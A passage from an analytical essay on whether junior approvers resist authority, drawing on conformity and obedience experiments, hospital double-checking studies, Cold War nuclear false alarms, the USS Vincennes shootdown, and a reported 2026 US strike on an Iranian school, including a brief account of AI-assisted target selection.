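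Subjects facing a single opponent made errors only 3.6% of the time. The rate rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, and larger groups raised it little further. An approver who disagrees with one colleague about a plain fact may therefore feel little pressure to give way, but disagreeing with a whole team is likely to be much harder.

Asch then gave the subject a partner who answered correctly. Subjects' error rate fell to roughly 9%, a quarter of the rate against a unanimous group. They felt warmly towards the partner and said he inspired confidence, but they denied that he was the reason they had resisted the majority.

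The exact figures may not apply today. Later studies found that conformity varies with age and culture, and it may have declined since the 1950s.

### Allies who are wrong or change sides

A dissenter helped subjects resist the majority even when he was wrong himself. In one version, the majority chose a wrong line and a lone dissenter chose an even worse one. Subjects made errors only 9% of the time, about as rarely as with a truthful partner, even though the dissenter contradicted them too. A dissenter who was less wrong than the majority reduced the majority's effect by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate ones like his. By analogy, a colleague who proposes a smaller penalty might lead an approver to compromise instead of refusing.

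In 1971, the psychologists Vernon Allen and John Levine gave subjects an ally with obviously poor eyesight, whose thick glasses and complaints about his vision made him an unreliable judge of the lines. Subjects still conformed less than they did against a unanimous group, although an ally with normal eyesight reduced conformity more.

An ally who changes sides can undo the benefit. In another of Asch's experiments, a partner answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of the 27 subjects resisted the majority completely. The partner then joined the majority, and subjects began to yield about as often as if they had never had one. When the partner instead left for an appointment with the dean, subjects' errors rose less. Similarly, an approver who has refused might find it easier to hold out after a colleague who supported the refusal goes off shift than after that colleague gives in.

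### Two peers who stopped

In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), Milgram asked whether peers could also help people defy an authority. His 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, describes the procedure. Three "teachers" sat at the shock machine, but two were confederates. One confederate read out the word pairs, the other told the learner whether his answer was right, and the real participant pressed the switches.

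At 150 volts, when the learner first protested strongly, the confederate reading the words refused to go on and moved to another part of the room. The experimenter told the participant to take over the reading. At 210 volts the second confederate also quit, saying, "I'm not willing to shock that man against his will." The experimenter then ordered the participant to continue alone.

Four of the 40 participants went on to 450 volts, compared with 25 of the 40 who had heard such protests but had no rebellious peers. Like Asch's subjects, most of those who stopped denied that their peers' example had been critical.

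However, one refusing peer may not be enough. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, a confederate refused to continue at 90 volts and the participant took over. Of 30 participants, 19 (63%) were ready to go past 150 volts, slightly less than the 70% in his basic version. With so few participants, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 30 percentage points.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Burger's confederate quit before the learner had asked to be let out, so he may have seemed squeamish. Burger's sessions also ended before the point where Milgram's second peer quit. But Burger's experiment more closely tests what a single colleague can do, and its result is a reason not to expect too much from one dissenter.

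A dissenting superior had a larger effect. Milgram had two experimenters of apparently equal rank disagree in front of 20 participants, one ordering them to stop and the other to continue. One participant had already quit, 18 stopped as soon as the disagreement began, and the last stopped one step later. But when one of the experimenters gave up his position at the control desk and took the learner's place in the chair, his demand to be released had no more effect than an ordinary learner's, despite his title.

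Nobody in these experiments had a career at stake, and the participants did not know their allies. A real colleague could have more influence, because an approver knows whether to trust that colleague's judgement, or less, because both depend on the same commander for promotion.

### When a peer presses the switch

Peers can also make it easier to take part in harm. In another variation, a confederate pressed the switches while the participant did supporting tasks. Only three of 40 participants refused to continue to the end. Milgram compared the other 37 to officials who shuffle papers or load ammunition and never see themselves as the ones doing harm.

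An approver could feel the same way if somebody else fires the weapon or collects the fine. The second of two approvers has a further reason to feel this way, because a colleague has already consented. The second consent may be just as necessary as the first, but it may not feel decisive.

### Why an ally helps

An ally might help by supplying information. If so, an approver who sees a colleague refuse should suspect a problem with the recommendation, and one who sees a colleague approve should be reassured. The effect should be strongest when the colleague knows something the approver does not. Allen and Levine's result partly supports this, because the ally with better eyesight helped more. But information cannot explain why a badly wrong dissenter helped Asch's subjects about as much as a correct one. Information may matter more to an approver than it did to those subjects, who could see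 the lines for themselves.

An ally might instead show that refusal is possible. One of Milgram's participants said "the thought of stopping didn't enter my mind" until the two peers put it there. Participants also saw that nothing much happened to the peers who quit. On this account, a colleague's refusal should make it easier for an approver to refuse, even if the colleague has misjudged the facts, but it should deter the approver from refusing if the commander punishes the colleague. Seeing a colleague approve should make little difference. This cannot be the whole explanation either, since Asch's subjects had dissented for six rounds before their partner deserted them, and many then gave in even though they knew they could dissent.

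The third possibility is that an ally shares the blame. Two approvers who refuse can face an angry commander together, while two who consent can each tell themselves that the other was also responsible. An approver who sees a colleague refuse or consent should therefore be more likely to do the same, even if the colleague knows nothing useful. Milgram thought the three teachers shared responsibility for the shocks until the peers left, which concentrated it on the participant. The need for company would also explain why desertion was so damaging, although a partner who changes his answers gives the subject a reason to doubt his own.

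All three explanations predict that seeing one person refuse will make others more likely to refuse. If information or shared blame matters, seeing one person approve will also make others more likely to consent. A second approver is therefore most useful if they might openly dissent, and may reinforce consent if the first signature is already on the screen when they begin.

### Second checks in hospitals

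Nurses who check each other's drug doses provide a partial test. In an independent double check, the second nurse works from the original order without hearing the first nurse's conclusion. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second part of the answer, such as the name of the drug.

Most double checks in practice seem to be primed. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites a study in which Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the observed doses. Nurses did a primed check for 3,296 of these and an independent one for only 36. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. Only 231 doses lacked a complete double check, so a modest benefit is still possible.

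Double checks looked more useful when they were optional. Nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses when they chose to have a colleague check and 37 when they did not. That could mean people check more carefully when they want a second opinion, but the nurses were also less likely to ask for one when they were busy with something else.

A rule requiring two signatures can encourage nurses to treat checking as a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, calls the resulting primed checks "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An approver who sees similar recommendations all day could easily come to think the same way.

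Nurses also miss errors they look at directly. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses reached the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without recognising the error. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to conclude that double checks prevent more errors than single checks.

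Some simulations are more encouraging. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) report in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* that seven of 21 pairs of nurses caught planted errors when double-checking, compared with two of 22 pairs assigned to single checks. Most pairs in both groups missed the errors.

A larger trial tested whether independence helps by having 82 nurses from two children's hospitals look for planted errors, sometimes with single checks and sometimes with independent double checks. The double checks caught 78% of errors and the single checks 66%. Only nurses with at least five years' experience did better with double checks, catching 83% of errors compared with 63% with single checks. Less experienced nurses caught 67% with double checks and 73% with single checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

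*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, in Hospital + Healthcare, reports that less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. The researchers attribute the difference to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. If junior approvers behave similarly, adding a second approver could make the first one less careful.

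The article's title overstates the case against independent checks by experienced nurses, but the article makes a stronger case against compulsory double checks. It cites an evaluation that followed 4,417 children for 40 months after mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs ended. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase.

These studies are about noticing unintended mistakes. They do not test whether a second nurse would refuse to give a dose that the first nurse and a doctor insisted on, so they are better evidence about information and effort than about the courage to refuse.

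### When to show the first decision

Hiding the first approver's decision keeps an approval from influencing the second approver, but it also hides a refusal that could have encouraged them to refuse too. Showing only refusals would not solve this, because a second approver who saw no refusal would infer that the first had approved.

A better system might have both approvers record a decision and a reason before either sees the other's. It would then show each approver the other's decision and reason before anyone acted. Someone who had consented could read a colleague's reason for refusing and withdraw consent, and if both had refused, each would learn that the other had too.

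This would not protect them from a commander who sent the case back until both agreed. If one gave in, the other would be in the position of Asch's subjects after their partner joined the majority.

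## What did officers do when they doubted a warning or an order to fire?

Most officers who doubted a warning or an order to fire tried to find out whether it was genuine. No low-ranking person refused a direct order to fire in any of the well-documented cases. Stanislav Petrov, the best known of these officers, doubted a computer's warning in 1983, but nobody had ordered him to launch. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, an officer suggested that an approaching aircraft might be civilian, and the captain shot it down about three minutes later.

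| Person | Standing | What he doubted | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanislav Petrov, 1983 | Lieutenant colonel, duty officer | A satellite warning of five missiles | Judged it a false alarm |
| Vasily Arkhipov, 1962 | Chief of staff of a submarine brigade | A captain's belief that he was under attack | Reportedly calmed the captain |
| William Bassett, 1962 (disputed) | Captain, senior launch officer on the shift | A coded order to launch | Reportedly demanded clarification |
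| Harold Hering, 1973 | Major, in training | Whether a future launch order would be lawful | Asked his instructor |
| Unnamed officer, USS Vincennes, 1988 | Below the ship's captain | Whether an aircraft was a fighter | Said that it might be civilian |
| David Carlson, USS Sides, 1988 | Commander of a nearby frigate | Whether the same aircraft was a threat | Did not press his doubt |

### Petrov and the five missiles

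On 26 September 1983, Petrov was in charge at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting American missile launches. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes. Oko reported one missile and then four more. According to DePastino, writing for a veterans' organisation, Petrov was supposed to tell headquarters, which would tell the general staff, who would tell the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Andropov could then approve retaliation.

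Petrov's task was to report the warning, not to fire. He distrusted it, partly because an attack with only five missiles made little sense to him. The Soviets had also rushed the computer system into service. DePastino writes that Petrov "did nothing", but in the more familiar version he told his superiors it was a false alarm. In both versions, he withheld the confirmation that would have sent the warning up the chain of command.

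Petrov was under some pressure. Another officer shouted at him to stay calm and do his job, according to a press account held by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. Petrov was certain that if he had reported a strike, "nobody would have said a word against it". If he was right, his superiors would have deferred to his judgement of the machine, as a junior might defer to theirs.

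The evidence for what Petrov thought and felt that night is his own recollection, given to reporters years later. He played down his role, saying in a 2004 interview quoted by Russia Matters that foreigners "tend to exaggerate my heroism".

Of all these officers, Petrov came closest to being an approver, because he could delay the process by not confirming a machine's warning. But he was challenging a sensor, and no superior had asked for an attack, so his case is weak evidence of whether he would have defied a general who had already decided to retaliate.

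### False alarms at NORAD

American officers faced similar warnings and checked them against other sensors. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a full-scale Soviet strike. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the apparent strike had the unmistakable pattern of an attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

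*False Alarm*, a memo to President Carter in the National Security Archive, explains that the system had automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Officers in different places could therefore see the same warning without any independent evidence of an attack.

Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, a former defence secretary. The military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, woke him with a call at three in the morning to say that about 250 missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that Brzezinski was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. It gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. Radar and satellite reports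 had shown no attack.

NORAD's computers produced more false warnings in June 1980. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that some bomber crews started their engines on 6 June. Officers dealt with that warning without the high-level conference call that a nearly identical one had triggered three days earlier. Starting an engine is easy to reverse, so the crews could obey first and leave the checking to others.

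According to Time, Defence Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action because of ambiguous computer data. He was too confident, because a few successful checks cannot prove that every future check will work. But these memos were written at the time of the alarms, so they are better evidence than memories recorded decades later. They describe a procedure for resolving doubt, and nobody in them had to refuse an order.

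### The captain of submarine B-59

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, four Soviet submarines sailed towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, one of them, B-59, surfaced among American warships because its batteries were exhausted. Valentin Savitsky commanded the boat, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was also aboard.

The National Security Archive (2022) has published Arkhipov's only known public account, a talk he gave in 1997. He said that American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, fired more than 300 shells and blinded Savitsky with searchlights. He said Savitsky could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once the submarine was underwater nobody would have wondered whether the planes had been firing at it or only near it. Arkhipov said that after a couple of minutes "it became clear" that they were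 not under attack, but he said nothing about his own part.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in a 2012 interview that Savitsky panicked, called for a dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. By his account, a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

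Ketov was not on B-59, and the three crew members who later described the incident did not see this exchange. Peace News reports that all three said the torpedo order came earlier, while the boat was still submerged. The accounts agree that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo but disagree about when. The commanders left it out of their draft report from December 1962, but this is weak evidence against the story because they spent decades trying to suppress it.

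Peace News also says that Savitsky needed the consent of the other two senior officers aboard to fire, which would have given Arkhipov a veto. But the National Security Archive says that a commander could use his weapons in war, and Savitsky thought war had begun. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov didn't have to use a veto, because telling Savitsky about the signals he had missed was enough.

Arkhipov was hardly a junior officer. Peace News calls him Savitsky's superior, and even as chief of staff he had more standing than an ordinary officer on the boat. He also faced the same danger as Savitsky, since a nearby nuclear explosion could have killed them both.

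### A disputed launch order on Okinawa

John Bordne, then a low-ranking airman, says that on 28 October 1962, the day after the B-59 incident, his missile crew on Okinawa received an order to launch. *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015) gives his account. The crew's launch officer, Captain William Bassett, controlled four missiles with warheads of about 1.1 megatons each. A coded message arrived by radio at the end of a weather report, and every part of the code matched.

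Bassett was suspicious because US forces had not gone to their highest alert and because three of his four targets were outside Russia. He pretended the message was unclear and asked for it again, but the major at the operations centre repeated it unchanged. Meanwhile, a lieutenant at another site ordered his crew to launch. Bassett told a second officer there to send two armed airmen to shoot the lieutenant if he went ahead without further authorisation.

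Bordne says he then pointed out that the major had shown no sign of stress while repeating the order. Bassett telephoned the major and demanded that he either raise the alert level or tell the crews to stand down. The major told them to stand down.

The Japanese news agency Kyodo had first reported the story in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, citing an unnamed member of Bordne's crew as confirmation. In Stars and Stripes' *Cold War Missileers Refute Okinawa Near Launch*, that man says he was in the power room and knew nothing of a launch order until Bordne told him, shortly before the newspaper interviewed him. Six other airmen from the Okinawa sites disputed the story. One, who had belonged to a team that reviewed launch crews' work, was positive that such an incident would have involved his team. Air Force historians found no record of the incident.

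Mindling (2025), a veteran who maintained the same type of missile in Germany, adds technical objections in his rebuttal, *Near Nuclear Launch*. A former Okinawa launch officer told him that crews there had no launch keys and did not know their targets. That officer arrived in 1965, so procedures could have changed since 1962. But if crews did not know their targets in 1962 either, Bassett could not have become suspicious in the way Bordne describes. Mindling also found no evidence that Pacific air forces had reached the alert level in Bordne's account.

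The political scientist Scott Sagan told Stars and Stripes that missing records would not be strong evidence against the story, because officials sometimes cover up embarrassing events. Mindling himself accepts that something unusual may have happened that night. But one man's memory, which his surviving colleagues contradict, is not enough to establish that a crew refused to launch.

Even if Bordne is right, the senior officer on the shift held up the launch, not a junior one. Bordne also describes a lieutenant who was ready to fire, so his account would be evidence of obedience as well as refusal.

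### A question about the president

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. After class, he asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* He had assumed that checks and balances prevented one man from ordering a launch on a whim. The Air Force removed him from missile duty.

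A launch officer can use a matching code to confirm that an order is authentic, but not that it is lawful or that the president is sane. Hering's case is the only one of these that raises this problem directly, because he asked about an order that the president intended to give. He lost his post even though he asked at the safest time, in private and with no launch pending.

The Air Force had reason to want officers who would not hesitate. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on an enemy believing that crews will launch when ordered, and an officer in a bunker knows little about the president's state of mind. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), which is openly sympathetic to Hering, reports that the Air Force's reliability screening was supposed to weed out trainees who asked questions. If that description is accurate, the screening would have made the crews on duty less likely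 to refuse an order than officers in general.

### A warning that USS Vincennes might be tracking an airliner

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the downing from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. A sailor linked the airliner to a signal that Iranian F-14 fighters used, though the signal had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground. Others in the control room then treated the airliner as an F-14.

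At 06:51 GMT, an officer whose name the Navy blacked out saw the aircraft climbing slowly. He jumped up and told Captain Will Rogers and his air-warfare adviser "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, describes the warning as "essentially ignored".

Rogers held his fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, the distance at which he had said he would shoot. But the general who reviewed the investigation attributed this to a lack of matching electronic signals, not to the officer's remark. The published timeline, which has many deletions, records no second attempt by the officer to persuade Rogers.

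The sailor coordinating tactical information was much more persistent, but he was wrong. He used every gap on a busy voice circuit to report on the aircraft, and began to say that it was descending towards the ship when it was still climbing. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The investigators suspected that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. He had informally become a leader because he thought the officer responsible for coordinating air defence was weak and inexperienced.

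Rogers's adviser passed on the false reports without checking the display in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said. A steep authority gradient cannot explain this part of the disaster, because senior officers listened to a subordinate and trusted him too much. Encouraging people to speak up would not have helped unless somebody had also checked their reports.

Rogers also asked his headquarters, under Rear Admiral Anthony Less, whether it agreed with his plan to fire. Headquarters agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. It had no data link to check the identification in time. The admiral had far more authority to object than a low-ranking approver would, but he was relying on the same mistaken report as Rogers.

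The computer aboard the cruiser Vincennes showed the aircraft's correct altitude and was receiving its civilian code. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. A general habit of doubting computers would not have prevented both disasters, because Petrov was right to distrust his, while the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust theirs.

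### What the frigate nearby knew

Commander David Carlson was watching the same aircraft from USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles away. He was one rank below Rogers, who had tactical control of Sides. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, Carlson recalls judging the aircraft no threat because it was slow, climbing and giving off no radar signals. When he heard that Rogers intended to shoot it down, he was astonished, but he thought, "He must know something I don't know."

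Some of Carlson's crew had identified the aircraft as a flight carrying pilgrims. They told investigators they had reported this to the ship's tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. Carlson says he learned of it only after the missiles hit. He later regretted not pressing Rogers to look again.

Carlson publicly criticised the Vincennes. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports that he wrote about its "Robo Cruiser" nickname in 1989. He therefore had a reason to stress his better judgement, but the official investigation supports his main point, that he had assessed the aircraft as no threat.

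A month before the shootdown, the previous captain of the Sides, Robert Hattan, had objected more successfully to one of Rogers's orders. Rogers wanted the frigate to fall in behind an Iranian warship that was searching a merchant vessel. Hattan protested over the radio that this would inflame the situation and strongly recommended backing off. Headquarters agreed, released the Sides from Rogers's control and told the Vincennes to keep its distance. This account comes from Hattan and Carlson. Rogers's book presents him as the cautious one.

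Hattan was challenging an order that Rogers meant to give. He held the same rank as Rogers, though he was less senior, and he had time to argue. He also did not have to change Rogers's mind, because headquarters could hear his objection and overrule Rogers.

### How many of them were junior?

None of the people who clearly changed an outcome was junior in the way a first officer or a trainee doctor is. Petrov was in charge at his post, Arkhipov was at least close to his captain in standing, and Hattan commanded his own ship. Bordne's story, the least reliable of these, is the only one in which a low-ranking person's remark helped stop a launch.

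Junior sailors on the Sides recognised a civilian flight, and a junior officer on the Vincennes suspected one. But none of them could stop Rogers from firing, so they depended on a superior to listen, understand and act within minutes.

Circumstances as well as rank affected how easily officers could refuse. Petrov could stop the warning by not confirming it, and the blocked stairway on B-59 may have given Arkhipov the time he needed. Being a major did not protect Hering, who had no control over a launch and found nobody willing to take up his question.

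### Why the cases give no refusal rate

People remember near-disasters that have a hero. Few people would know Petrov's name if he had reported an attack and the general staff had then found the mistake. If an officer's obedience had started a nuclear war, there might have been nobody left to study it.

The surviving stories establish that some officers will withhold a confirmation, but the proportion could be 10% or 90%. Suppose 20 officers each receive a false warning. Two do not pass it on, and the other 18 pass it to superiors who catch the error. Historians may later write about the two. If 18 had withheld the warning instead, the surviving stories could look much the same.

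In a message reproduced in Tovish's article, the nuclear-weapons researcher Bruce Blair describes two mistaken orders. During the 1967 Middle East war, a nuclear-armed aircraft crew on a carrier received a real attack order instead of an exercise order. In the early 1970s, Strategic Air Command sent out an exercise launch order as a real one. Both orders failed the code checks, so the rules required the crews not to act, and they did not need to defy anyone.

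The Vincennes case, like the cockpit transcripts, has the opposite bias, since people know about it only because the captain fired. Between 2 June and 2 July 1988, American ships in the area made 150 radio challenges to aircraft, including two airliners, and shot none of them down. A sailor's doubt may have mattered in some of those encounters, but nobody investigated them. Inquiries into more recent drone and missile strikes have the same bias. An experiment that gives many people the same faulty recommendation can measure how often they reject it, but without the fear or consequences of a real attack.

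## What happened to junior analysts' doubts before mistaken strikes?

In February 2026 a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, about seven years after an American intelligence analyst had identified the building as a school. The analyst had recorded this in a computer tool with no link to the military's target database, so the people choosing targets never learned of it. The database showed senior commanders a warning that its information was years out of date, but they reportedly went ahead anyway. No press report describes anyone telling the analyst to keep quiet.

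### The school beside the base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the military, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show the two sharing a compound, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, a summary of a CNN investigation. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard.

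The strike came on 28 February, a school day and the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet* (2026) describes teachers calling parents to collect their children after bombs began falling on Tehran. Some children were still waiting when the missiles hit. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13.

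The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door on the same day, and Just Security notes that no other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawks. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the military's own preliminary inquiry also indicated that the missiles were American. President Trump nevertheless said in June, "I don't think it was us." As of that month, the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

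### A note in the wrong tool

The analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. A US official told the Associated Press that the discovery was "not sufficiently made known" across military staffs and intelligence agencies. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

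It is unclear how strongly the analyst objected, because each account paraphrases the note differently. The Decoder reports that the analyst flagged changes at a site, while the Associated Press reports that the analyst identified a school. US senator Tim Kaine (2026), in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, writes that the analyst "raised concerns about the accuracy" of the military label, and later that American intelligence had warned that the school "should be removed" from the target list.

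An analyst who recorded that a building had become a school may not have known it was a target, and if so, the note was an observation rather than a challenge. If the analyst asked for the school's removal, somebody may have read a clear challenge and dismissed it. The weaker claim, that the analyst only recorded the change, has better support because Kaine was relying on public reporting and writing to demand answers. If it is right, teaching the analyst to speak more assertively would probably have helped less than telling the analyst who was using the old label, or having the tool pass the correction on.

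Lack of time does not explain the failure. The officer who suspected that USS Vincennes was tracking an airliner spoke up about three minutes before the captain fired, whereas the analyst's note existed for about seven years. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building more than once during that time without updating the database. Kaine says they kept revalidating the building as a legitimate target.

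One possible reason is that each reviewer began with an entry that already labeled the building as military. If so, they were like the Sydney nurses who checked a drug dose after a colleague had told them part of the answer. This is a guess, because the military has not published how the reviews worked.

Old photographs don't fully explain the mistake either. The New York Times found that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. That would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the fence and separate entrance appeared. A fence doesn't prove that a building is a school, but it is a good reason to ask what the building is for. The label seems to have been older than the pictures, and nobody checked it against them.

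### The warnings that commanders bypassed

In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence when they approved the strike lists. The warnings were automated messages in the system that staff used to develop targets. A senior officer had to approve each target before it could join a strike list. Common Dreams, quoting CNN, reports that commanders received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's three sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

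Analysts had been trying to update thousands of targets before the war began. According to Harici, they started with moving targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to US forces, and gave fixed facilities lower priority. That order makes sense if the worry is that a target has moved, but it delays checks on fixed buildings, which can be converted to other uses, such as schools.

The 2019 note containing the crucial fact did not reach a commander. The automated warning that did reach commanders showed only that the record was old, which was also true of other targets on the list, some with information more than ten years out of date. A commander who sees the same warning repeatedly cannot tell from it which target is a school. An analyst in the room could have told the commander that there were children in the building.

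This puts the strike somewhere between a mistake and an intended order. The commanders apparently meant to hit a naval base and did not know about the school. But if CNN's sources are right, they knew the information was old and chose to accept the risk. Repeating that it was old would have told them nothing new, but telling them about the school might well have stopped them.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that a closer look at satellite images, or simply an internet search, could have prevented the strike. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But the earlier reviews had missed it, and a hurried re-check of only the existing record might have missed it again.

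A basic search would not have taken long. The US hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder cites. At an illustrative ten minutes each, searching for all of them would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. A proper review of the intelligence would take much longer, but even a quick search had a fair chance of catching a school that was listed online.

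US targeting doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, asked for it. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had discussed or cross-checked this target with the Israeli military.

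The evidence for the bypassed warnings is weaker than the number of articles suggests. Harici, Common Dreams and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) all repeat CNN's report, which relies on three anonymous people. The analyst's note has somewhat better support. The Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times each describe it from their own sources, although these could be the same people. Anonymous officials may also want to shift the blame from commanders to an old database, or from the agency that maintains the database to the commanders.

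### Staff cuts and a fired director

Hegseth had cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. CENTCOM's team of ten civilian-casualty specialists shrank to one full-time employee. He also cut a Pentagon office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which then stopped updating the military's no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who had worked there since 2024, told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date.

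These changes do not fully explain the bombing, although a former Pentagon official called it their natural result. The note had gone unread since 2019, years before the cuts. The cuts may still have removed a late chance to correct the error, since an entry on a no-strike list would have recorded the school where planners were supposed to look. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's main AI targeting project, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

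The Pentagon's treatment of an earlier assessment is clearer evidence of a steep authority gradient. In 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assessed US attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities and contradicted Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that the assessment angered the White House and Hegseth, and that the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

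An analyst who had watched that happen would have good reason to hesitate before delivering unwelcome news. But no source says that such fear affected the choice of targets in Iran, and it cannot explain why nobody acted on a note written in 2019 for its first six years.

It may have affected what happened after the strike. The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit its target, and within a week they had indicated that the US was responsible for hitting the school. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered this stage, and that senior leaders did not want a repeat of the dispute over the nuclear sites. Another US official said the reason was instead that an independent investigation had replaced the third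 stage, and that the two could not run together.

### What investigators have released

The general who led the independent investigation gave CENTCOM his findings in April 2026, according to members of Congress. In May the head of CENTCOM said the full investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports. In late July Kaine was still asking when the report would come out. He also asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target after they do. Any answers would show whether the analyst had a better option than leaving a note.

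The Pentagon had been quicker to admit its mistake in Kabul, where a US Hellfire missile killed ten civilians on 29 August 2021. It took responsibility and gave details of the operation in less than a month. After Minab, even officers still choosing targets in Iran may have had little chance to learn from the error. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews with those involved, so that only a handful of officers could see it.

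### Did AI choose the school?

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account establishes whether the school was one of them, and nobody has shown publicly that it was.

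Officials told The New York Times that the strike probably resulted from a common human error, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. Amnesty International USA objects that the public still has no information about AI's role in the decision. It also says that Anthropic's chief executive has admitted not knowing whether or how the military used the company's software to select targets.

The human explanation fits the other evidence better, because the wrong label predates any of this software. Kaine also describes the target lists as "preselected". But AI could have contributed without making the original error. A program that ranks targets from a database will treat a school as a naval building if the database labels it as one, and may move the entry up the list before anyone looks at it.

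Some targeting experts want more automation, such as a program that compares each target with public maps and flags mismatches for a person to examine. A warning that the map shows a school would be much harder to dismiss than the warnings in the Minab case that a record was old. It would still depend on a commander being willing to stop and look.

### Which failures come from an authority gradient?

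The 2019 note didn't get through mainly because the tool it was typed into had no connection to the target database. The same note from a colonel would not have reached the database either. Rank could still have mattered a little, because a colonel might have known whom to telephone and felt entitled to do it.

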